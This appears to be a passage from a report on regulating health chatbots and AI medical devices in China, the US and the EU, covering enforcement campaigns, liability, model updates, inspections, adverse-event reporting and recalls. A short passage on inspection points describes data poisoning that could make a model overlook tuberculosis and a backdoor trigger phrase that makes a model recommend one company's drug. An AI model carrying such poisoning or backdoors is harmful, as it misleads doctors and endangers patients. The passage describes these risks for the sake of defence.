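The CAC ran two campaigns in 2026 that affected health chatbots. The first, a four-month campaign that began in April, included checks on whether large models had completed registration and had safety reviews in place, according to Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026). The CAC announced its first results in July. They involved Huawei, Alibaba, Zhipu, Xiyu and DeepSeek, and concerned data security and harmful content, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks such cases.

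The second campaign, which began in November and is due to last two months, targets false health claims online, including those made with AI. The examples in the CAC's *中央网信办部署开展“清朗·整治科普健康类网络谣言”专项行动* (2026) include copying a well-known doctor's face or voice to sell products and getting a chatbot to produce fake survival rates to market supplements. Platforms must also check the credentials of accounts that claim medical expertise.

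This campaign covers what people publish. If a blogger tells a million followers that blood pressure pills make arteries brittle, officials can find the post and remove it. They have no such post to find when a chatbot wrongly reassures a million users, because each user gets a different reply in private. No regulator appears to have penalised Ant over Afu's medical answers.

A harmed user can still sue. On 7 September 2026 China's highest court, the Supreme People's Court, published its first opinion on AI disputes, telling judges to consider the risks of the particular use. *以人为本智能向善* (人民法院报, 2026) explains that the user has to show that the provider was at fault, unless a law provides otherwise. Mr Chen, for example, could argue that a careful service would have asked about broken skin before it recommended alcohol.

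Courts have so far ruled both for and against providers whose AI made up answers. 人民法院报's *技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任* (2026) mentions one case in which the provider was not liable and another in which the provider was liable after its model made up criminal charges. The article also covers defective AI products, for which a user normally doesn't have to prove fault. This rule would help patients considerably if judges treated health chatbots as products rather than services.

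### The American line between wellness and diagnosis

The American exemption for decision-support software covers only advice to health professionals, so apps that advise patients don't qualify. Two FDA policies give some consumer software leeway.

The FDA's *general wellness* policy, revised in January 2026, exempts low-risk products that promote a healthy lifestyle. These products may help people sleep, exercise or lose weight, and may mention a chronic disease if doctors widely accept that healthy habits help people prevent it or live with it. Afu's weight-loss plans would probably fit, but a list of possible causes of a cough would not.

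The FDA has also said it doesn't intend to enforce device requirements against software that uses a checklist of common symptoms to suggest possible conditions and when to see a doctor. The patient app resembles such a checklist, but it also interprets blood tests and suggests an antibiotic. The agency's August 2026 discussion paper points towards a stricter approach to such advice.

Large chatbot companies describe their products with these limits in mind. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026 as a separate part of ChatGPT where users can connect their medical records and fitness apps. The company said it was meant to support medical care and was not intended for diagnosis or treatment, but a user can still upload a blood test and ask what is wrong.

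Some states have acted on narrower problems:

- Illinois banned AI therapy in August 2025. Licensed therapists may use AI for tasks such as scheduling, but it may not make treatment decisions or conduct therapy with clients. Each violation can cost up to $10,000.
- California has, since January 2026, barred AI products from using titles or phrases that suggest a licensed professional is giving the advice. A service called "AI Doctor" might have to change its name there.

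The California law would help someone like Mr Hu if a chatbot posed as a dentist, but not the man with the cough, because a chatbot can still tell him to rest as long as it doesn't claim to be a doctor.

### What Europeans have to be told

In the European Union, the patient app is a medical device and needs a certificate from a notified body. The provider of a general chatbot with no medical purpose has a much lighter duty. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has required the provider to make sure users know they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious.

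This duty is easy to meet and prevents one kind of deception. But providers should test compliance over a whole conversation, because a banner at the top does little good if later replies describe the chatbot as a member of staff.

### Access and false reassurance

Many people who ask a chatbot about their health have no easy alternative. A villager may live hours from a specialist, and even in a city a consultation may last only a few minutes. Shen Qi of Fudan University told Shanghai Observer that about seven in ten doctors in her team's survey had seen patients who brought health information from AI. Nearly half of the doctors thought this information helped patients understand their illness.

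The same article describes a woman who asked a chatbot about calcification on a breast scan. Its answers made her increasingly worried, until a hospital found nothing wrong. A Shanghai dermatologist said that AI sometimes mistakes eczema for psoriasis. She usually cancels the appointment when patients use such an answer to question her competence.

False reassurance is more dangerous than needless worry, and its harm depends on what the patient would otherwise have done. Suppose 500 people with tuberculosis in a rural area and 500 in a city use the patient app. The app correctly tells 80% of them to see a doctor and reassures the rest. When its advice contradicts what people had planned to do, half follow it.

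| | Would have seen a doctor anyway | Extra people who go | People who now stay home | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rural area | 200 (40%) | 120 | 20 | +100 |
| City | 450 (90%) | 20 | 45 | −25 |

Under these assumptions, the same app helps in one place and does harm in the other, because it does good only if it sends a larger share of sick users to a doctor than would have gone anyway. Afu's many users in smaller cities therefore count in its favour, but only a study of what they do after reading its answers could show whether it helps them. In the British study of public users, chatbots didn't improve people's choice of what to do next.

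### What a disclaimer should decide

Companies have a reasonable case for disclaimers, because a chatbot can't examine anyone and it is honest to say so. If regulators gave disclaimers no weight and companies blocked health questions in response, people in places with few doctors would lose the most.

A disclaimer shows only whether the company warned the user, which matters when a court decides who was at fault. A service's legal status should depend on what it does, and a disclaimer reveals little about that. Within seconds, Mr Chen's service gave him a product for his symptom and a way to buy it, whatever wording appeared at the top of the page.

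A regulator could check whether the phrase "for reference only" matches how the product behaves. Testers could describe the man's cough in 100 different ways and count the replies that name a likely disease, recommend a drug or tell him he doesn't need a doctor. If most replies do at least one of these things, the phrase doesn't describe the service well.

The regulator wouldn't then have to demand a full device trial. For an app that explains test results and sends people to a doctor, it could require a published test of how often the app misses emergencies and diseases such as tuberculosis. Users would learn far more from that than from a filing number. An app that recommends a drug and earns money from the sale should face stricter requirements, including a pharmacist's review before the order goes through.

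## How model updates and failures in use are controlled

A regulator approves one version of a product, but the maker usually goes on to fix bugs and add training data, and a hospital may find a fault that no trial caught. Device law therefore also covers changes after approval and harm discovered in use. In China, these rules apply to the CT version of the sample product but not to the version that reads only notes and report conclusions, because the latter isn't a device.

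### Which changes need approval in China

The Chinese rules sort changes to a registered device into three groups. A substantial change that could affect safety or effectiveness, such as a new intended purpose, needs *change registration*, which is a new approval from the authority that registered the device. For some administrative changes, such as a new company address, the maker only has to file a record. The maker handles all other changes under its own quality system by testing the change, recording the result and keeping the file for inspectors.

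Under the 2022 guideline, the rules for updating AI software depend on what caused the change. If the maker altered the algorithm itself, for example by using a different network structure, the update normally needs change registration. If the maker only trained the same algorithm on more data, the update needs change registration when its test results differ significantly from those of the last registered version, whether they are better or worse.

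"Significantly" has its statistical meaning here, so whether a drop in performance counts depends partly on the size of the test. Suppose the registered version found 90% of 400 sick patients and the new one finds 86% of another 400. The gap would have to exceed about 4.5 percentage points to be significant, so the maker could release the worse version without approval. With 1,600 patients in each test, the threshold would be about 2.3 points, and the same drop would be significant. Reviewers should therefore fix the size of the test in advance, because a small test makes it easier for the maker to avoid needing approval.

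Comparing each update with the last registered version, not with the previous update, prevents a slow decline in performance. If a model registered at 90% loses two percentage points in each of three updates, no update differs significantly from the version before it, but the third, at 84%, differs significantly from the registered version.

China's market regulator, 国家市场监督管理总局, set deadlines for approving device changes in its 2021 registration measures. Reviewers have 90 working days for a change to a Class III device and 60 for Class II, and another 60 if they ask for more documents. The authority then has 20 working days to decide and 10 to issue the papers. A Class III change can therefore take 24 weeks, or 36 weeks plus the maker's response time if reviewers ask for more documents.

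In a June 2025 notice, the NMPA promised to simplify change registration for AI devices whose performance improves while the core algorithm stays the same. It also said changes to innovative high-end devices would go through the special innovation review. Simplified registration would help the maker of a nodule detector that retrains the same network every year, but would do little for a product whose supplier replaces the whole language model.

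### Learning from new patients

A product that keeps learning in use can change without anyone deciding to release an update, so Chinese makers normally have to turn this function off, except in research. According to Fangda in Chambers, a maker that wants an exception must first use its quality system to validate what the software has learned, then apply for change registration where required, and deploy the update only after approval.

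American and European specialists have discussed a looser arrangement. *Artificial Intelligence*, a handbook chapter from RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals, gives the example of a hospital that uses software to predict sepsis. The hospital begins to record two more blood markers, which the maker has already shown the software can use. The hospital may then train its own copy of the software on these markers, within the maker's limits and by the maker's procedure. The maker remains responsible for the device.

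Training the software at each hospital could make it more accurate for that hospital's patients. But after a year, 50 hospitals would be running 50 different models, and a fault report from one would be of little use to the others. Under the Chinese rule, hospitals forgo the local improvement, but they all run a tested version.

This distinction is less clear for language models, because their answers can change while the network stays the same. If the hospital adds a new tuberculosis guideline to the documents that the sample product searches, the product may give different advice the next day, even though it has not "learned" in the technical sense. The maker should still treat the document library as part of the version and test changes to it, because a badly worded or outdated guideline can do as much harm as bad training.

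### The American plan for changes approved in advance

In the United States, a maker can ask the FDA to approve certain future changes together with the device. Congress created this option in December 2022, and the FDA finished its guidance for AI devices two years later, as Fox (2024), in *FDA finalizes AI-enabled medical device life cycle plan guidance*, reported. The document is called a *predetermined change control plan*, and it has three parts:

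- The description lists the specific changes the maker intends to make.
- The protocol sets out, for each change, where new data will come from, how the maker will retrain the software, which tests the new version must pass and how it will reach users.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and of all of them together.

The maker of a version of the sample product limited to chest complaints might plan to retrain it twice a year on records from new hospitals. The protocol could require that no test patient appears in the training data, that sensitivity for tuberculosis and lung cancer falls by no more than two points, and that the list stays the same when a tester rewords the notes. If a new version passes, the maker can release it without another application. The maker can't use the plan to release a version that fails only on tuberculosis, no matter how much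 better it is at everything else.

The plan can only cover changes within the device's intended use, so it normally couldn't cover extending the device to heart disease or selling it to patients. Changing the plan itself generally needs FDA review too, because otherwise a maker could lower the pass mark after a disappointing test.

Replacing the underlying language model is hard to get approved in advance because the maker can't describe a model that doesn't exist yet. The maker could write "we will move to the supplier's next model if it passes our tests", but the FDA might reasonably find that too vague to approve. The maker's best argument would be that the tests matter more than the network's design, which is convincing only if the tests cover nearly everything the product does.

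Advance plans let makers correct faults in weeks, which benefits patients. But the maker runs the tests itself, using criteria it may have written years earlier, and a new model can fail in ways those criteria don't cover.

An American plan for model updates has no effect abroad. *Adaptive AI Medical Devices* (Chen, 2026) notes this for the European Union and Japan. Japan has its own scheme, called IDATEN, but China's 2022 guideline has nothing comparable. A company that sells the same product in several countries may therefore have to run an old version in one country and the new version in another.

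In the European Union, the maker of a certified device has to tell its notified body about planned changes and get approval for those that could affect safety, performance or the conditions of use. Eidel (2020), in *Machine Learning Software as a Medical Device*, wrote that notified bodies were then treating any update of a machine-learning model as significant. The AI Act is more flexible about systems that continue to learn, since changes that the maker planned and the notified body assessed at the start don't count as substantial modifications. The maker still has the separate duty under device law to report planned changes and get approval where required.

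The trade website CMGM's *Updating an AI Medical Software's Algorithm Triggers Completely Different Compliance Consequences* stresses that the procedure depends on the market. For the sample product, if it were an approved device everywhere, the likely results are these:

| Change | China | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting a spelling mistake on the screen | Quality system | Quality system | Quality system |
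| Retraining on more data, with no significant change in results | Quality system | Covered by an approved plan, or a documented decision that no application is needed | Ask the notified body |
| Replacing the underlying model | Change registration | Probably a new application | Notified body approval |
| Letting patients use it at home | Change registration | New application | Notified body approval |

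### When the supplier replaces the model

The CT variant of the sample product runs on a language model that its maker rents from a large technology company. If the supplier replaced this model with a newer one overnight, after the NMPA had registered the variant, the product would still look exactly the same to the county hospital's doctors.

An updated model may be more accurate overall but miss more cases of a particular disease. For example, the new model might put the right diagnosis first for 85% of patients, up from 82% with the old one. Among 10,000 patients, that is 300 more correct answers. But if 100 of those patients have tuberculosis, and the share for whom the product lists the disease at all falls from 90% to 80%, ten more people with tuberculosis may go home with the wrong drug.

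The maker would have to retest far more than the diagnosis:

| What to retest | How the new model might fail |
|---|---|
| Reading the notes | It treats "no weight loss" as weight loss |
| Reading the CT image | It overlooks small shadows that the old model found |
| Ranking diseases | It drops tuberculosis from the list |
| Drugs and doses | It suggests an adult dose for a child |
| Stability | Its list changes when the doctor rewords a sentence |
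| The maker's instructions | It ignores an instruction that the old model followed |
| The link to hospital records | It returns a list that the records system can't display |

The test of a single disease can be smaller than the original trial, because the maker can run the same stored records through both versions. Only patients on whom the versions disagree reveal a difference. If the versions are equally good, the number of sick patients needed to rule out a loss larger than a margin m is about:

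n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × d ÷ m²

Here d is the share of patients for whom one version is right and the other wrong. If d is 8% and the margin is five percentage points, n is 7.84 × 0.08 ÷ 0.0025, or 251 patients. Twenty dangerous diseases would take about 5,000 records, which is a lot of work, but no patient has to wait for a result.

If the supplier changed the model without telling anyone, the maker and the hospital might not notice, and the NMPA would not find out until the maker applied for a change or an inspector compared version numbers. The maker can check for such changes by sending the model the same records every night and comparing its answers with stored ones. A sudden change in many of the answers suggests a new model, though answers can also vary slightly for technical reasons. The maker then has to find out whether the change matters.

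A contract is the better safeguard. RAPS's *Software as a Medical Device* suggests that makers who build on another company's device may need a quality agreement and a way to monitor that company's updates. The same terms would suit a rented language model. The agreement should fix the version, require written notice of changes and keep the old version available.

Even six months' notice before a supplier retires the old model may be too short. Retesting might take eight weeks and a Class III change review without complications takes about 24, so the maker would need about 32 weeks but have only 26. If the old model is retired before the NMPA approves the new one, the maker would have to switch the product off or run an unapproved version. Under the 2021 measures, a registered device is one that matches its certificate and attachments, so a hospital using the unapproved version might in effect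 be using an unregistered device.

The simplest solution is for the maker to download a model and keep it on its own servers, where no supplier can replace it. The maker then has to find and fix security flaws itself, and its product may fall behind newer ones. A county hospital is probably better off with a tested model, even if it is slightly older.

Makers that prefer to rent a model may have another way to give reviewers information that the supplier won't share with the makers themselves. Chinese applicants may refer to a *master file*, a confidential technical file that another company has submitted to the regulator, if the file's owner agrees. A model supplier could use one to describe its training data without showing the data to the maker. But a supplier with hundreds of millions of ordinary users may not want medical customers enough to prepare the file.

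With the basic version, the supplier could replace the model every week without approval in China, and only the hospital's contract and its own tests would protect patients from a bad update.

### What inspectors look for

The NMPA's inspection centre published its *人工智能医疗器械检查要点*, the inspection points for AI medical devices, on 10 November 2026. It had released a draft on 8 October and taken comments until 28 October. The document guides inspectors and companies but adds no new approval requirement. The centre says it will adjust the points as technology and standards change.

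According to 医疗器械创新网, the points cover a product's development from analysing users' needs, through collecting, sorting and labelling data, to training the algorithm. They also set requirements for quality assurance, staff, design and delivery. A company's quality system must suit the product's algorithm and where it runs. It must also cover sales and service after release, as well as work contracted to other firms, such as development and testing. An inspector should therefore be able to ask how the maker controls a rented model, although a supplier that sells the same model to everyone might deny that it does contract development.

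The points concentrate on four security risks:

- *Poisoned data* are false examples that someone has put into the training set. A few hundred invented records in which every long cough turns out to be bronchitis could teach a model to overlook tuberculosis. To investigate, an inspector needs to know where each batch of records came from and who changed it.
- A *backdoor* makes a model misbehave only when it meets a certain trigger. It might recommend one company's drug whenever the notes contain a particular phrase. Ordinary tests would miss this because they wouldn't contain the phrase, so the maker has to control who can alter the model.
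- *Model theft* can mean copying the model's files or asking it so many questions that a rival can train an imitation. The thief could then look for weaknesses at leisure. Access records and limits on the number of questions help.
- *Leaks* can come from the database or from the model itself, if it repeats parts of a patient's record that it saw in training.

An earlier draft guide from Beijing's regulator shows what staff records an inspector might expect. Companies would have to name one manager responsible for all data work and keep the training materials and test results of everyone who labels data. They would also have to record where outside doctors mainly practise. If many labels later proved wrong, inspectors could find out who made them and what instructions the labellers had.

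An inspector can confirm from signed records that the maker followed its procedures, but this doesn't prove that the AI's advice is good. The procedures may never have included a test for missed tuberculosis, for example. For a language model, the most useful check may simply be to compare the version running in a hospital that day with the version on the certificate.

### Why a wrong sentence may never be reported

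After a device goes on sale, its maker must monitor it for harm. China's 2021 inspection points for monitoring adverse events require the maker to have a designated department that actively collects reports, investigates them, controls the risk and writes regular risk assessments. If the remedy changes the product in a way that needs approval, the maker must apply for that approval.

An *adverse event* is an event during normal use of a device that injures someone or could do so. The maker must report a suspected case within seven days if it involves a death, and within 20 days if it caused or could have caused a serious injury. Hospitals have the same deadlines and must also tell the maker. A doctor who suspects an adverse event doesn't have to prove that the device was at fault before reporting it.

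Incident reporting works fairly well when an infusion pump stops, because a nurse sees it stop, but wrong advice from software leaves no such sign. If the sample product omits tuberculosis and the doctor agrees, the patient's record contains the doctor's diagnosis and prescription. A specialist in another city who finds the disease three months later sees a colleague's mistake, may not know that the first hospital used software, and has no reason to report a device.

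When a doctor notices an error, the patient is usually not harmed. For example, a doctor who sees that the AI has suggested ten times the right dose corrects it and moves on. The error probably counts as a reportable event because it could have killed someone, but a busy doctor won't fill in a form for every bad suggestion. The maker therefore hears about few of the errors that doctors catch and almost none of those they miss.

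In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) linked 823 AI devices to 943 American adverse-event reports from 2010 to 2023. More than nine in ten reports concerned just two products, but the other devices are unlikely to have been almost free of faults. The American reporting form has categories for events such as breakage, but little room to report that software worked less well for one group of patients or slowly became less accurate.

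In a June 2025 notice, the NMPA promised to define types of adverse event for AI devices and to explain what makers should report. A category for cases where the AI fails to give needed advice would be especially valuable. The NMPA also supports active monitoring, where researchers search medical data for signs of harm instead of waiting for reports, though the first project concerns heart and blood vessel implants.

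For the sample product, the maker could add a button that lets a doctor mark an answer as wrong and automatically stores the answer and the model version. This would capture some of the errors doctors notice. To find the others, the hospital could compare the product's list with the patient's final diagnosis months later. If 40 patients had tuberculosis and the product had never mentioned it for 12 of them, the maker would have reason to investigate, even if no doctor had complained.

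Fangda writes in Chambers that China has no dedicated monitoring system for medical AI that isn't classed as a medical device. The text-only version could therefore make the same mistake for years without anyone being legally required to count it.

### How a recall works for software

Under Chinese rules, a recall can consist of a warning, new instructions or a software update, without the product going back to the factory. In the most dangerous cases, the maker has to notify users within one day. The NMPA can also order a recall.

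A maker can correct software that runs on its own servers for every hospital at once. But the correction may itself need approval, and a hurried fix to a language model can cause new errors elsewhere. While waiting for approval, the maker can return to the registered version, if it still has a copy, or switch off the faulty function. The sample product could stop suggesting drugs but continue to list diagnoses.

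Replacing the software doesn't help people who have already received bad advice. If the maker learns that its product missed tuberculosis for two months, somebody has to search the logs for patients with long coughs and call them back. A recall plan should include this step, which is possible only if the hospital has stored the software's answers.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Patel and colleagues, 2025) examined 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. It found 182 recalls involving 60 of the devices. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and the most common cause was an error in diagnosis or measurement. The early failures suggest that better testing before sale would have found some of the faults. The other 890 devices aren't necessarily safer, because a company that monitors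 its product closely also finds more reasons to recall it. None of the 950 devices was generative, so the figures provide little evidence about language models.

### Enforcement in China

Fangda's August 2026 guide in Chambers found no public case of a Chinese recall or warning specific to medical AI. At the American recall rate of about 6%, roughly ten of the 154 Chinese devices approved by mid-2025 would have been recalled. Most of the Chinese devices are newer than the American ones, and some recalls may not have mentioned AI, so the absence doesn't show that regulators ignored known faults. Underreporting of software errors could also explain it.

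The public penalties have been for using unregistered AI software and for breaches of health data, which are easier to prove than bad medical advice. In June 2023, for example, authorities fined a Beijing company that developed software for analysing human genes because its data security was inadequate. An official can establish that a certificate is missing or a database is open without judging any diagnosis. To act against a registered product that gives bad advice, the NMPA would need a record of the advice, the software version that gave it and what happened to the patient.
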